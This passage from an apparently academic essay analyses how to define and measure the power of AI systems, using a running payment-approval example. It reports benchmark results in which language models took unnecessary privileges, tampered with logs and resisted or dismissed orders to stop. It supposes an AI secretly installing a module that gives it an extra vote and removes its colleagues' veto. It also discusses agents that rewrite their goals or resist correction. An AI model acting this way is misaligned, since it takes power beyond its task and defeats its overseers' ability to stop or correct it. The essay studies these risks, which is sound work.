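Whether the power then belongs to the company depends on the definition. De Luca requires that B act for A's sake, so a system that serves only other people's purposes might have no power of its own. POWER, however, averages over goals regardless of where they come from, and M doesn't involve goals at all. Even when the company sets the purpose, it may not control how the system pursues it. The company may never have wanted anyone to try to influence the auditor, and it may not notice that the system is doing so. Shea's distinction is therefore more useful for deciding whom a power serves than who can stop its use.

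### AI systems as societal actors

A third position avoids the question of purposes. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating some AI systems as a fourth societal actor, alongside people, the state and enterprises. It compares these systems to corporations, which the law came to treat as actors because people already had to deal with them, not because anyone thought they had minds.

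On their criterion, an entity functions as an actor when others must organise their behaviour around its operations, must respond to its outputs as decisions, and can't easily bypass or override it. One of their examples is a fraud-detection system whose alerts lead a bank to freeze accounts. A market doesn't qualify, because its effects come from many participants rather than one organised entity.

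They divide power into five kinds, all of which AI systems can hold:

| Kind of power | What its holder can do | Examples for AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Allocate or withhold resources | Autonomous procurement, marketplaces for AI agents |
| Epistemic | Control data and information systems | Models that draw inferences, synthetic data |
| Narrative | Shape opinion and behaviour through communication | Algorithmic curation, AI companions |
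| Authoritative | Command on the basis of accepted legitimacy | Decisions that people have delegated, reliance on diagnostic systems |
| Physical | Apply force or restrict movement | Robotics, control of physical systems |

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues think that AI's power is currently most obvious in its epistemic and narrative forms, and that epistemic power strengthens the other kinds. In the payment example, the AI system might also write the summaries that the director and the auditor base their votes on. Those summaries could affect more payments than its own vote does.

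The five kinds are a checklist rather than a measure, and the criterion behind them gives different answers for different people. In 2020, the UK government used an algorithm to assign grades to students whose exams it had cancelled. By that criterion, the algorithm was an actor for the students, who could not get around it, but a tool for the government, which abandoned it after a public outcry and returned to teachers' assessments. Under Lazar's condition about effective control, the power would belong to the government.

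The criterion is also broad enough that a traffic light arguably meets it, since drivers must respond to it and can't override it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues narrow the class by listing further qualities, including opacity and being deeply embedded in institutions. These two qualities make a system hard to understand or remove, but a system with both could still follow a fixed rule.

They describe AI's legitimacy as borrowed from the people and institutions that rely on it. This fits the approver's vote, which counts only because the company's rules give that role institutional power.

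### A causal test for agency

Another approach is to test by experiment whether a system is an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change size if the pipe were wider.

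Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

If the mouse chooses left, the chance is 0.30. If someone then changes the probability of cheese on the right to 0.1, the two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will go left.

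To represent this, Kenton and colleagues extend the usual causal model. An ordinary model of the mouse has variables for its choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. They add a mechanism variable for each, which represents how that variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule, the mechanism for its position is how slippery the ice is, and the mechanism for getting the cheese is where the cheese tends to be.

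The test is whether the decision rule changes when the mechanisms that determine an action's consequences change. Making the ice more slippery in every trial changes a mechanism, so the mouse can learn and adjust its decision rule. Pushing the mouse to the left once changes its position but not a mechanism, and the mouse has no chance to adapt.

Kenton and colleagues use two further checks to identify decisions and goals:

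- Cut the link between the choice and its consequences. If the rule was adapting because of those consequences, it will stop adapting, which marks the choice as a decision.
- Cut the link between some other variable and its later effects. If the rule still responds to changes in that variable's mechanism, the agent values the variable for its own sake.

The mouse would stop adapting to the ice if its position no longer affected its chance of getting cheese, so its position matters to it only as a means of getting cheese.

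This gives a workable meaning to Lazar's condition that a system be "able to do otherwise", which is unclear for a program that always gives the same output for the same input. In this sense, the AI system could have voted otherwise if it would have voted differently had the effects of its vote been different.

The test also helps separate goal-directed influence from side effects. Suppose the auditor starts paying more attention to short notes than to long ones, and the AI system starts writing shorter notes. If it does so because short notes get more of her attention, its influence on her is goal-directed.

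Kenton and colleagues found a similar problem in a proposed design for a content recommender. The recommender would maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks, which its designers hoped would remove any incentive to shift users' opinions. But if developers build that model from past clicks, it will reflect how recommendations change people's opinions, and the recommender will adapt its choices accordingly.

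An agent in this sense may still have no power. For example, an AI adviser that everyone ignores could count as an agent, because it would change its advice if the advice had different effects, but its M over payments would be 0.

### Where does the agent end?

The result of the test depends on what counts as part of the system. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat won't change its behavior, so it isn't an agent on its own. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most policies that come from reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards. The finished policy doesn't adapt, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

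In the payment example, suppose the company swaps the wiring of the AI system's two buttons, so that "yes" records a no and "no" records a yes. The test could locate the agent in three different places:

| What casts the third vote | What happens after the swap | What passes the test |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed script | It presses the same buttons until someone rewrites it | The script together with its programmers |
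| A trained policy that no longer learns | It presses the same buttons until someone retrains it | The policy together with its training process |
| A system that reads about the swap and adjusts | It presses the other button | The system itself |

In the first two rows, an assessor has reason to look for the power holder among the people who can rewrite or retrain the system. The system can still do harm, since a policy that can't adapt might release thousands of fraudulent payments before anyone retrains it.

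The number of agents in a system can also depend on how detailed the model of it is. In an "actor-critic" system, the critic predicts the reward for each action and the actor chooses an action on the critic's advice. A detailed model contains two agents, because the actor aims to follow the advice and the critic aims to predict accurately. A simpler model contains one agent, which tries to influence its environment to get rewards. Kenton and colleagues warn against a third model in which only the critic is an agent, because it wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence its environment. An assessor who examined an AI approver part by part might similarly find no part that aims to release payments and miss that the whole system does.

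The procedure has a more serious problem when two agents have the same goal. In one of the paper's examples, a robot helps a human satisfy the human's preferences, and the procedure assigns all their decisions to a single agent. It would likewise merge the director with an AI approver that had exactly the same goal as she did, even if she couldn't control its vote. Kenton and colleagues hope to fix this in later work. Until then, an assessor needs separate evidence about control to distinguish an operator's power from the system's when their goals match.

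*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that every attribution of agency depends on choices about where the system's boundary lies, what counts as causing its own actions, what counts as pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective. It proposes three classes of information processing and argues that only systems capable of the highest class can have agency.

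The objection is weaker against the causal test. Kenton and colleagues accept that the choice of variables is a frame, but once the variables are fixed, the result of the experiment doesn't depend on the observer. Two people may disagree about whether an AI system holds power only because one draws its boundary around the deployed model and the other includes the developer. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adapts the causal definition to systems of people, AI agents and their environment, where the choice of boundary comes up constantly.

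The guarantee that the procedure finds the right agents also depends on agents choosing optimally after every change and on the experimenter being able to alter every mechanism in ways the agents can learn about. A company is unlikely to meet these conditions for a deployed AI system, but it could still try simpler experiments, such as swapping the buttons.

### Do AI systems take more power than a task needs?

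An AI system that holds little power might still try to get more. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tests for this by having language models administer a simulated Linux computer. It defines power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task requires. For example, a model told to create a user account might do so but also give itself unrestricted access.

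The benchmark has five indicators:

- self-preservation;
- increasing autonomy, such as taking unnecessary privileges;
- acquiring resources;
- modifying the environment without authorisation;
- strategic concealment, such as tampering with logs.

The researchers tested seven models under four conditions, varying whether they threatened to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests and whether they warned it that they would check for shortcuts. Each model completed ten runs of ten tasks in each condition, for a total of 2,800 tasks.

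A language model acting as judge flagged 51 tasks, or 1.82%, for power-seeking. Human reviewers agreed with 40 of these. The threat of termination alone didn't increase power-seeking, since the judge flagged 1% of tasks with only the threat and 2% with neither the threat nor the warning. To check that the judge could recognise power-seeking, the researchers instructed one model to seek power in 40 further runs, and the judge flagged all of them.

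Azarm and colleagues then corrected each model's rate for the judge's errors. They scored refusals to obey an order to stop separately:

| Model | Corrected rate of power-seeking | Average score for resisting the order to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% | 0.713 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% | 0.029 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% | 0.340 |
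| Grok 4 | 0.78% | 0.295 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0 |

The order to stop was a security alert containing a code that the model's instructions had mentioned. The researchers couldn't send Claude a system message in the middle of a conversation, so the alert arrived as a user's message, and Claude Opus 4.6 often dismissed it as attempted manipulation for that reason. This may have been reasonable caution about a forged order, but it meant that an operator with the right code couldn't stop the work, which is a failure of effective control in Lazar's sense. The benchmark counts resisting termination as power-seeking, so leaving these refusals out of the main score makes the models look more compliant than they were.

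The highest rate, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, may overstate how often the model sought power, because it could see the names of later tasks and sometimes started on them without instructions. The researchers attribute this to hallucination more than strategy. Several choices could also have made the rates too low. The judge ignored unnecessary use of administrator privileges where this was standard practice, and human reviewers checked only a sample of the 2,749 tasks that the judge had passed. The tasks were also short, and the judge flagged 8.7% of those that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1% of those that took five or fewer. The rates may not apply to the newer models released since.

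The indicators are mostly based on the outcome-based account of power, because extra privileges, resources and protection from shutdown all widen the range of things a system could later do. Concealment is closer to power over other people, since it stops overseers from responding. Like the counterfactual account, the benchmark needs a baseline, in this case the least access that the task requires. Deciding how much access that is often takes judgement.

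However, the benchmark counts attempts to gain power and doesn't measure how much power a model has. The models had administrator permissions from the start, so all of them could already do a great deal on the simulated computer. Grok 4 Fast had a rate of 0% with the same permissions, partly because it gave up on difficult tasks after a few turns. Similarly, an AI approver could have a rate of 0% even if the auditor copied all its votes.

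## What changes when an AI system can alter its own components?

An AI system can gain power by changing its surroundings, for example by giving itself extra privileges on a computer. It can also gain power through self-alteration, which means changing its own components, such as its abilities, decision rules or goals. The effect on its power depends on which component it changes.

### Rules, mechanisms and criteria

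*What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (Koch, 2026) separates a system's functional rules, which guide what it does, from the mechanisms that modify those rules and the criteria used to judge the modifications. In machine learning, a model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) act as rules. The optimiser that adjusts the weights is a mechanism, and the loss function that scores the results is a criterion.

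Koch uses these distinctions to define four regimes, according to the deepest thing that changes:

| Regime | What changes | Example for the AI approver |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Nothing in the system's organisation | It votes no on an invoice |
| Local | A low-level rule | It starts giving more weight to missing receipts |
| Structural | A control rule or a modification mechanism | It changes how it learns from past mistakes |
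| Evaluative | The criterion for judging changes | It stops preferring revisions that catch more fraud and starts preferring those that speed up payment |

Depth is independent of whether a system represents what it is changing. An optimiser can adjust millions of weights without representing them, and a system can hold a detailed description of itself that has no effect on what it does. Koch calls a change reflexive only if the system's representation of the target, or of the mechanism, helps cause the change. An engineer's ability to read and edit a model's weights is not evidence that the model can read or edit them itself.

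An observer can't identify the regime from a single change in behaviour, so Koch suggests testing the system on new tasks. If the approver has changed only a local rule, it will treat receipts differently but learn other things as before. If it has changed its learning mechanism, it will learn differently across many tasks.

A deeper change can affect more of the changes that follow. An approver that damages one of its local rules may misjudge some invoices. If it damages its learning mechanism, it may also lose the ability to notice and correct later errors.

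These regimes don't measure power, though. An AI approver could replace its criterion for judging revisions and still have only one of three votes. Its M would still be 1/2 if its colleagues vote at even odds. A much shallower change could give it far more control over payments.

### A second vote

Suppose that the AI system can add a module that gives it two votes, and that the company still releases a payment on two yes votes. Once the system has installed the module, a payment goes out exactly when

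v_D + v_A + 2v_M ≥ 2.

The system's yes is now enough to release a payment. If it votes no, the payment still goes out if the director and the auditor both vote yes. With everyone voting at even odds, the measures change as follows:

| | Before the module | After the module |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of release if the AI system votes no | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Chance of release if the AI system votes yes | 3/4 | 1 |
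| AI system's difference, M | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| AI system's empowerment | 0.19 bits | 0.56 bits |
| AI system's POWER | 7/12 | 5/8 |
| M of each colleague | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| What the AI system can guarantee alone | Neither result | Release |
| What the director and auditor can guarantee together | Release or refusal | Release |

Each colleague's vote now matters only when the AI system votes no and the other colleague votes yes, which happens one time in four. The two colleagues have also lost their joint veto. To be sure of stopping a payment, either of them now needs the AI system to vote no too.

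This change almost triples empowerment, because a refusal now happens only if the system votes no. POWER rises by only 1/24, because it averages over goals and the module doesn't help a system that wants refusals. When such a system votes no, there is still a 1/4 chance of release. None of the three numerical scores for the AI system shows that its colleagues have lost their veto, and that loss is what matters most to a company worried about fraud.

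As with the right to rewrite the approval rule, measuring only the next vote leaves out the system's power to install the module. Measuring the installation and the vote together shows that the system can already guarantee release. The installation by itself scores only 1/8, because it raises the chance of release from 1/2 to 5/8 if the system votes yes half the time.

### Decision rules as variables

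These figures assume that the director and the auditor go on voting as before. To represent how they might respond, we can use a causal game, introduced in *Reasoning about causality in games* (Hammond, Fox et al., 2023). It combines a causal model with several agents who each have their own payoffs. In the "mechanised" version, each agent's decision rule is itself a variable, and arrows show which other decision rules and features of the game it depends on. A "rationality relation" specifies which decision rules an agent might choose in response, for example only those that maximise its expected payoff.

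This makes it possible to distinguish a change that agents know about when they choose their decision rules from one that they don't. In one of Hammond and colleagues' examples, a worker decides whether to go to university, and a firm's hiring system sees that decision but not whether the worker is hard-working. Suppose a lottery decides who goes to university instead. If the hiring system learns of the lottery before choosing its rule, it stops treating a degree as a sign of hard work, and its best rule is to offer everyone a job. If it hasn't learned of the lottery by then, it keeps using the old rule.

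The same distinction affects the value of the second vote. Suppose the director and the auditor distrust the AI system and vote no on everything. Under the original rule, this would reduce the system's M to 0, because its yes vote alone could never release a payment. If the system has secretly installed the module, their no votes raise its M to 1, because payments now go out exactly when it votes yes. Colleagues who knew about the module could reduce the system's M to 0 only by voting yes on everything, which would release every fraudulent payment.

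Hammond and colleagues' model doesn't directly represent self-alteration. Arrows into an agent's decision rule can come only from other decision rules and from the parameters of the game, not from actions taken during play. So in the model, installing a module can't change the rule by which the AI system later votes.

A modeller could represent the change as an extra decision. The AI system would first choose whether to install the module and then vote, and a single decision rule would cover both choices, including how to vote with or without the module. This is enough for the second vote, but it treats the system as one agent with the same payoffs throughout, so it wouldn't work if the change altered the system's goals.

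Alternatively, the modeller can give the system a separate decision rule for each period and draw an arrow from its action in one period to its decision rule in the next. The system's payoffs could then also differ between periods. This goes beyond the published definition, and Hammond and colleagues leave models that better capture dynamic settings to future work. The modeller would also have to specify whether the system chooses its next decision rule to serve its present payoffs or its later ones.

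### Would an agent keep its goals?

Everitt, Filan and colleagues studied this choice for a single agent in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). In their model, each action includes what the agent does in the world and either the policy or the utility function (its goals) it will use at the next step. They deliberately exaggerated the agent's abilities by letting it make any such change at any time.

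They compare three ways in which an agent might evaluate a change. Suppose that the AI approver values release at 1 and refusal at 0, and its colleagues vote at even odds. It can adopt a new goal that values both results at 1. It would then have no reason to vote either way, so suppose that it would vote no. The three kinds of agent would evaluate the change like this:

| Agent | Goal used to judge results | Votes it expects to cast after the change | Value of keeping its goal | Value of changing it |
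|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The new goal | Irrelevant here | 3/4 | 1 |
| Ignorant | The present goal | Yes, as now | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Realistic | The present goal | No | 3/4 | 1/4 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal so that anything will satisfy it. The ignorant agent is indifferent to changing its goal and might do so by accident, since it doesn't foresee that its votes will change as a result. The realistic agent keeps its goal, because it expects that a later self with a different goal would fail to get payments released.

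Everitt and colleagues illustrate hedonistic change with a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. By typing a command instead of a move, the program can set its utility to 1 whatever happens on the board. After that, its only remaining goal may be to prevent anyone from undoing the change.

Everitt and colleagues' main theorem is that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose actions that are optimal by its original utility function in the situations it actually reaches. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard had already argued that such an agent would not modify its utility function, but assumed that the agent changes itself only when it expects a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues drop this assumption, so a realistic agent may make changes it regards as neutral, but none that make it worse at pursuing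 its original goal.

The paper calls these modifications safe, but only as measured by the original goal. If that goal is wrong, a realistic agent will resist correction for the same reason it refuses to corrupt itself. It may also stop itself from learning new values or exploring if it expects either to lower its present utility. The theorem also doesn't rule out tampering with inputs. The chess program might leave its utility function alone but alter the board display so that it always appears to be winning.

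A change that perfectly serves an agent's original goal can also reduce other people's power. The theorem covers changes to policies and utility functions, not to the number of votes an agent has, but a realistic approver that values release would install the second-vote module for the same kind of reason. The module raises the approver's chance of getting release from 3/4 to 1 and reduces its colleagues' power.

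The theorem also requires the agent to optimise perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider an agent whose choices can each fall short of the best available value by up to ε. If it discounts the future by a factor γ per step and can gain at most 1 per step, the worst-case loss from self-modification, as seen at step t, is

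min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)).

The loss can grow because a discounting agent gives little weight to distant harm, so a change that looks almost harmless now may be disastrous for the agent later. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the worst-case loss starts at 0.01, passes 0.1 at step 23 and reaches 10, the most the agent could lose, at step 67.

By contrast, errors in an otherwise perfect optimiser's knowledge don't build up this way. If its utility function is wrong by at most ε, its loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2 with the same numbers, however long it runs. The loss stays bounded because the agent never makes a change that looks worse under its own slightly inaccurate utility function.

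These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that real agents would deteriorate this badly. They assume unlimited self-modification and no human correction. But their result makes it unsafe to assume that a nearly rational agent will come close to preserving its goals.

Changing goals also creates a problem for measuring power. An AI system without a vote has a POWER of 1/2 in the payment example. Suppose it adopts a goal that values every result at 1. If an assessor scores it by this goal, it gets 1, more than the 2/3 a sole approver gets, although it still has no influence over any payment. Scores based on attainable value therefore have to use goals fixed independently of the change.

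Keeping the standard fixed also helps with what Koch calls the "evaluative lock". When a system revises its criterion for judging changes, it needs a criterion for judging that revision too. If it uses the old criterion, the new one is valid only by the old one's standards. If it uses another, we need to know where that one came from. Koch answers that some criterion must stay fixed during each judgement, though it may change later. For instance, a system that can be copied could give the new criterion to an isolated copy and judge the results by the old one. This allows a comparison, but it doesn't show that the old criterion was right.

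### Is it still the same system?

Suppose a company bars its AI approver from voting after a fraud, and the system then rewrites part of its code. Whether the ban still applies depends on what counts as the same system. If identity requires exactly the same code, the system can escape the ban by changing one line. If identity depends on the approver's account, the ban will also cover an unrelated program the company later installs under that account.

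Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, argues that sufficiently thorough self-modification leaves no unconditional answer to such questions. The argument represents a system with three operators, which are mathematical operations on its possible states:

- U, the update, turns one state into the next.
- D, the difference operator, labels the components that the system distinguishes.
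- R, the self-representation, builds a description of the system from those labels.

A criterion of identity is an operator, Π, that picks out the states with some property, such as a certain origin or pattern of behaviour. An update, U, preserves the criterion if the two operators commute, meaning that applying them in either order gives the same result (UΠ = ΠU).

In weak self-modification, some non-trivial Π commutes with U, D and R, so the system keeps a stable identity while other things change. In strong self-modification, U commutes with none of the components that D labels. Perrier proves that the disturbance usually spreads to R, and that any criterion preserved by both U and D must satisfy an additional condition. Perrier concludes that the system's identity then depends on what an observer chooses to hold fixed. Perrier also suggests that unlimited self-modification, which people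 often consider essential to superintelligence, may undermine the lasting identity they also attribute to a superintelligent system.

The mathematics alone doesn't support so strong a conclusion. An ordinary light switch can meet the formal conditions for strong self-modification. Let D label the positions "on" and "off", let U flip the switch, and let R be the same as D. Flipping commutes with neither position, and no non-trivial property in this small model commutes with both U and D. But nobody thinks a light switch becomes a different object when it is flipped. If we add its serial number to the model, flipping preserves that property, and the switch no longer meets the conditions.

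A superintelligent system might be able to change its serial number too, as Perrier could reply, but it wouldn't necessarily do so in every update. It stops being the same system only if an update destroys whatever property we had reason to treat as essential. Perrier's result is more convincing as a warning that someone has to choose that property, and that a system may be able to alter it. Koch argues similarly, without the algebra, that once the mechanisms and criteria can change as well as the rules, we have to specify what must stay constant for two successive organisations to count as the same system.

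Perrier notes that ordinary software gets its identity from outside, through version control, deployment systems and institutional records. These external sources can often track power too, since a vote that belongs to a role passes to whatever software the company assigns to that role. Abilities are harder to track because a changed system may lose some as well as gain others, so an assessor can't assume that a successor has all the powers of the system it replaced. For this reason, *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* treats keeping the predecessor's abilities as a separate condition. If the successor can do one new task but can no longer do another, neither system is more capable overall.

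### What a definition needs

Together, these cases give five requirements for a definition of power that can cover self-altering systems. No single account discussed so far meets all of them:

| Requirement | Accounts that help | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities indexed by time | Guarantees, POWER and empowerment, which depend on the current state | How many future steps to include |
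| Powers over one's own parts | Gilabert's definition, and a record that lists an agent's own components | Which parts to list separately |
| A rule for when the changed system is the same holder | Models that attach powers to roles | Who holds abilities that don't come from a role |
| A treatment of changed goals | M, empowerment and guarantees, which don't refer to the agent's goals; realistic evaluation, which judges changes by present goals | Whether the present goals are the right standard |
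| A limit to chains of powers over powers | A record of who can change what | Components that nobody has listed |

The second-vote module shows why an assessor needs both of the first two requirements. The AI system has one vote today, but it can guarantee release by installing the module to add another. A record of its current vote alone would omit this power, and a record of the guarantee alone would omit the installation step, which gives the company a chance to intervene.

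Measures that ignore the agent's goals have an advantage here, since M and the system's guarantees stay the same if the system starts to prefer refusals. But these measures can't show whether it will use its power differently. Tarsney's comparisons of attainable options predict which position an agent would choose, though they apply to the decision to install the module only if the system expects to keep its present goal.

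The last requirement is needed because second-order powers can form chains. For instance, if the AI system can edit its list of permitted tools, it can then install the module, which gives it a second vote. Without a stopping rule, an assessor could never say that the description was complete.

To find every component that the system could eventually change, we start with those it can change now, add any that it could change as a result, and repeat until a round adds nothing new. With a finite list of n components, this takes at most n rounds, because every round before the last adds at least one component. In the example, the list starts with only the permitted tools, the first round adds the module, and the second adds the number of votes.

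This shortcut works only if making one change never prevents another. If the system has room for just one new module, it may be able to add a second vote or a persuasion tool, but not both. The assessor then has to follow each possible sequence of records separately. The search is still finite if there are finitely many possible records, but it may be far too large to carry out.

### Changes that nobody can list

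Looking further ahead helps only with changes that someone has included in the model, and in Everitt and colleagues' model, no list of changes can be complete. An agent selects its next policy by name, and they prove that some policies must lack names. A policy assigns a choice to every possible history, and those histories include the agent's past choices of policy. If every policy had a name, there would be at least as many histories as policies. But there are always more ways to assign choices to histories than there are histories, and each of those ways is a policy, so there must be more policies than histories, which is a contradiction.

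This proof concerns all mathematically possible policies, whereas a real AI system can adopt only those that a program can carry out. Programs can be listed, for instance in order of length, but no general method can determine what every program would do. Testing the present system has limits too, because even if it fails at a task, something it could build might succeed.

It may be easier to limit the effects of self-alteration than to list every possible change. Suppose the payment program accepts only one yes or no from the AI system, and the system can't alter that program. Then the system's vote can't count twice, however it rewrites itself. The director and the auditor keep their joint veto without anyone having to predict the system's future code. The action-based account suits this approach because its guarantees cover every action the system could take through that channel.

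The guarantee covers only that channel, though. A rewritten system might become much better at persuading the auditor through the notes it attaches to invoices. She would keep her formal veto, but the system's M over payments might rise from 1/2 almost to 1. And a guarantee about the payment program is worthless if the system gains access to it. An assessor who can't list every possible change to the system therefore still needs a reliable list of the ways it can affect the world. Tětek and colleagues warn that even this boundary may be unclear for an agent that is part of its environment, since it might alter itself indirectly by influencing its operator or exploiting a bug.

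### How far do present systems alter themselves?

Most current systems have little power to alter themselves while running. Koch points out that an ordinary language model doesn't change its weights as it answers a question. A conversation may change how the model responds, but its weights usually stay fixed until developers train it again. This training is a change imposed from outside if the "system" means only the model. If the system also includes the training process, it might be modifying itself, but the model gains no new power over its own weights.

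The Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system from 2025, rewrites the code it uses to improve itself. Koch places it among systems that change their own structure, but says that people still specify the criteria for selecting changes. Perrier describes it as also altering part of its evaluative framework. They agree that some of the framework remains fixed, so the system is not an example of unlimited self-modification on either description.

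AI companies provide more evidence of systems helping to build other systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The number of lines each engineer merged per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024, then began to climb in 2025.

By the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, according to the company's own figures. The amount of code is a poor measure of progress, and HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Anthropic also says that AI systems can't yet fully improve themselves and that it isn't inevitable that they will.

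A tool that writes its own software comes closer to altering itself. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had written about 90% of its own code. But writing the code for a program's next version is different from changing the program while it runs. If people decide whether to release the new version, they can reject a change before it takes effect, whereas a system that can install its own changes can do so without anyone's approval.

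In the payment example, an AI system that drafts the second-vote module for its successor still has an M of 1/2 and can't guarantee release. But if its engineers approve every draft without reading it, the system is in practice close to one that can install the module itself. HotHardware describes Anthropic's engineers as directing and reviewing Claude's work. How often they find and reject a harmful change would be better evidence of whether they control what Claude builds than the share of code it writes.
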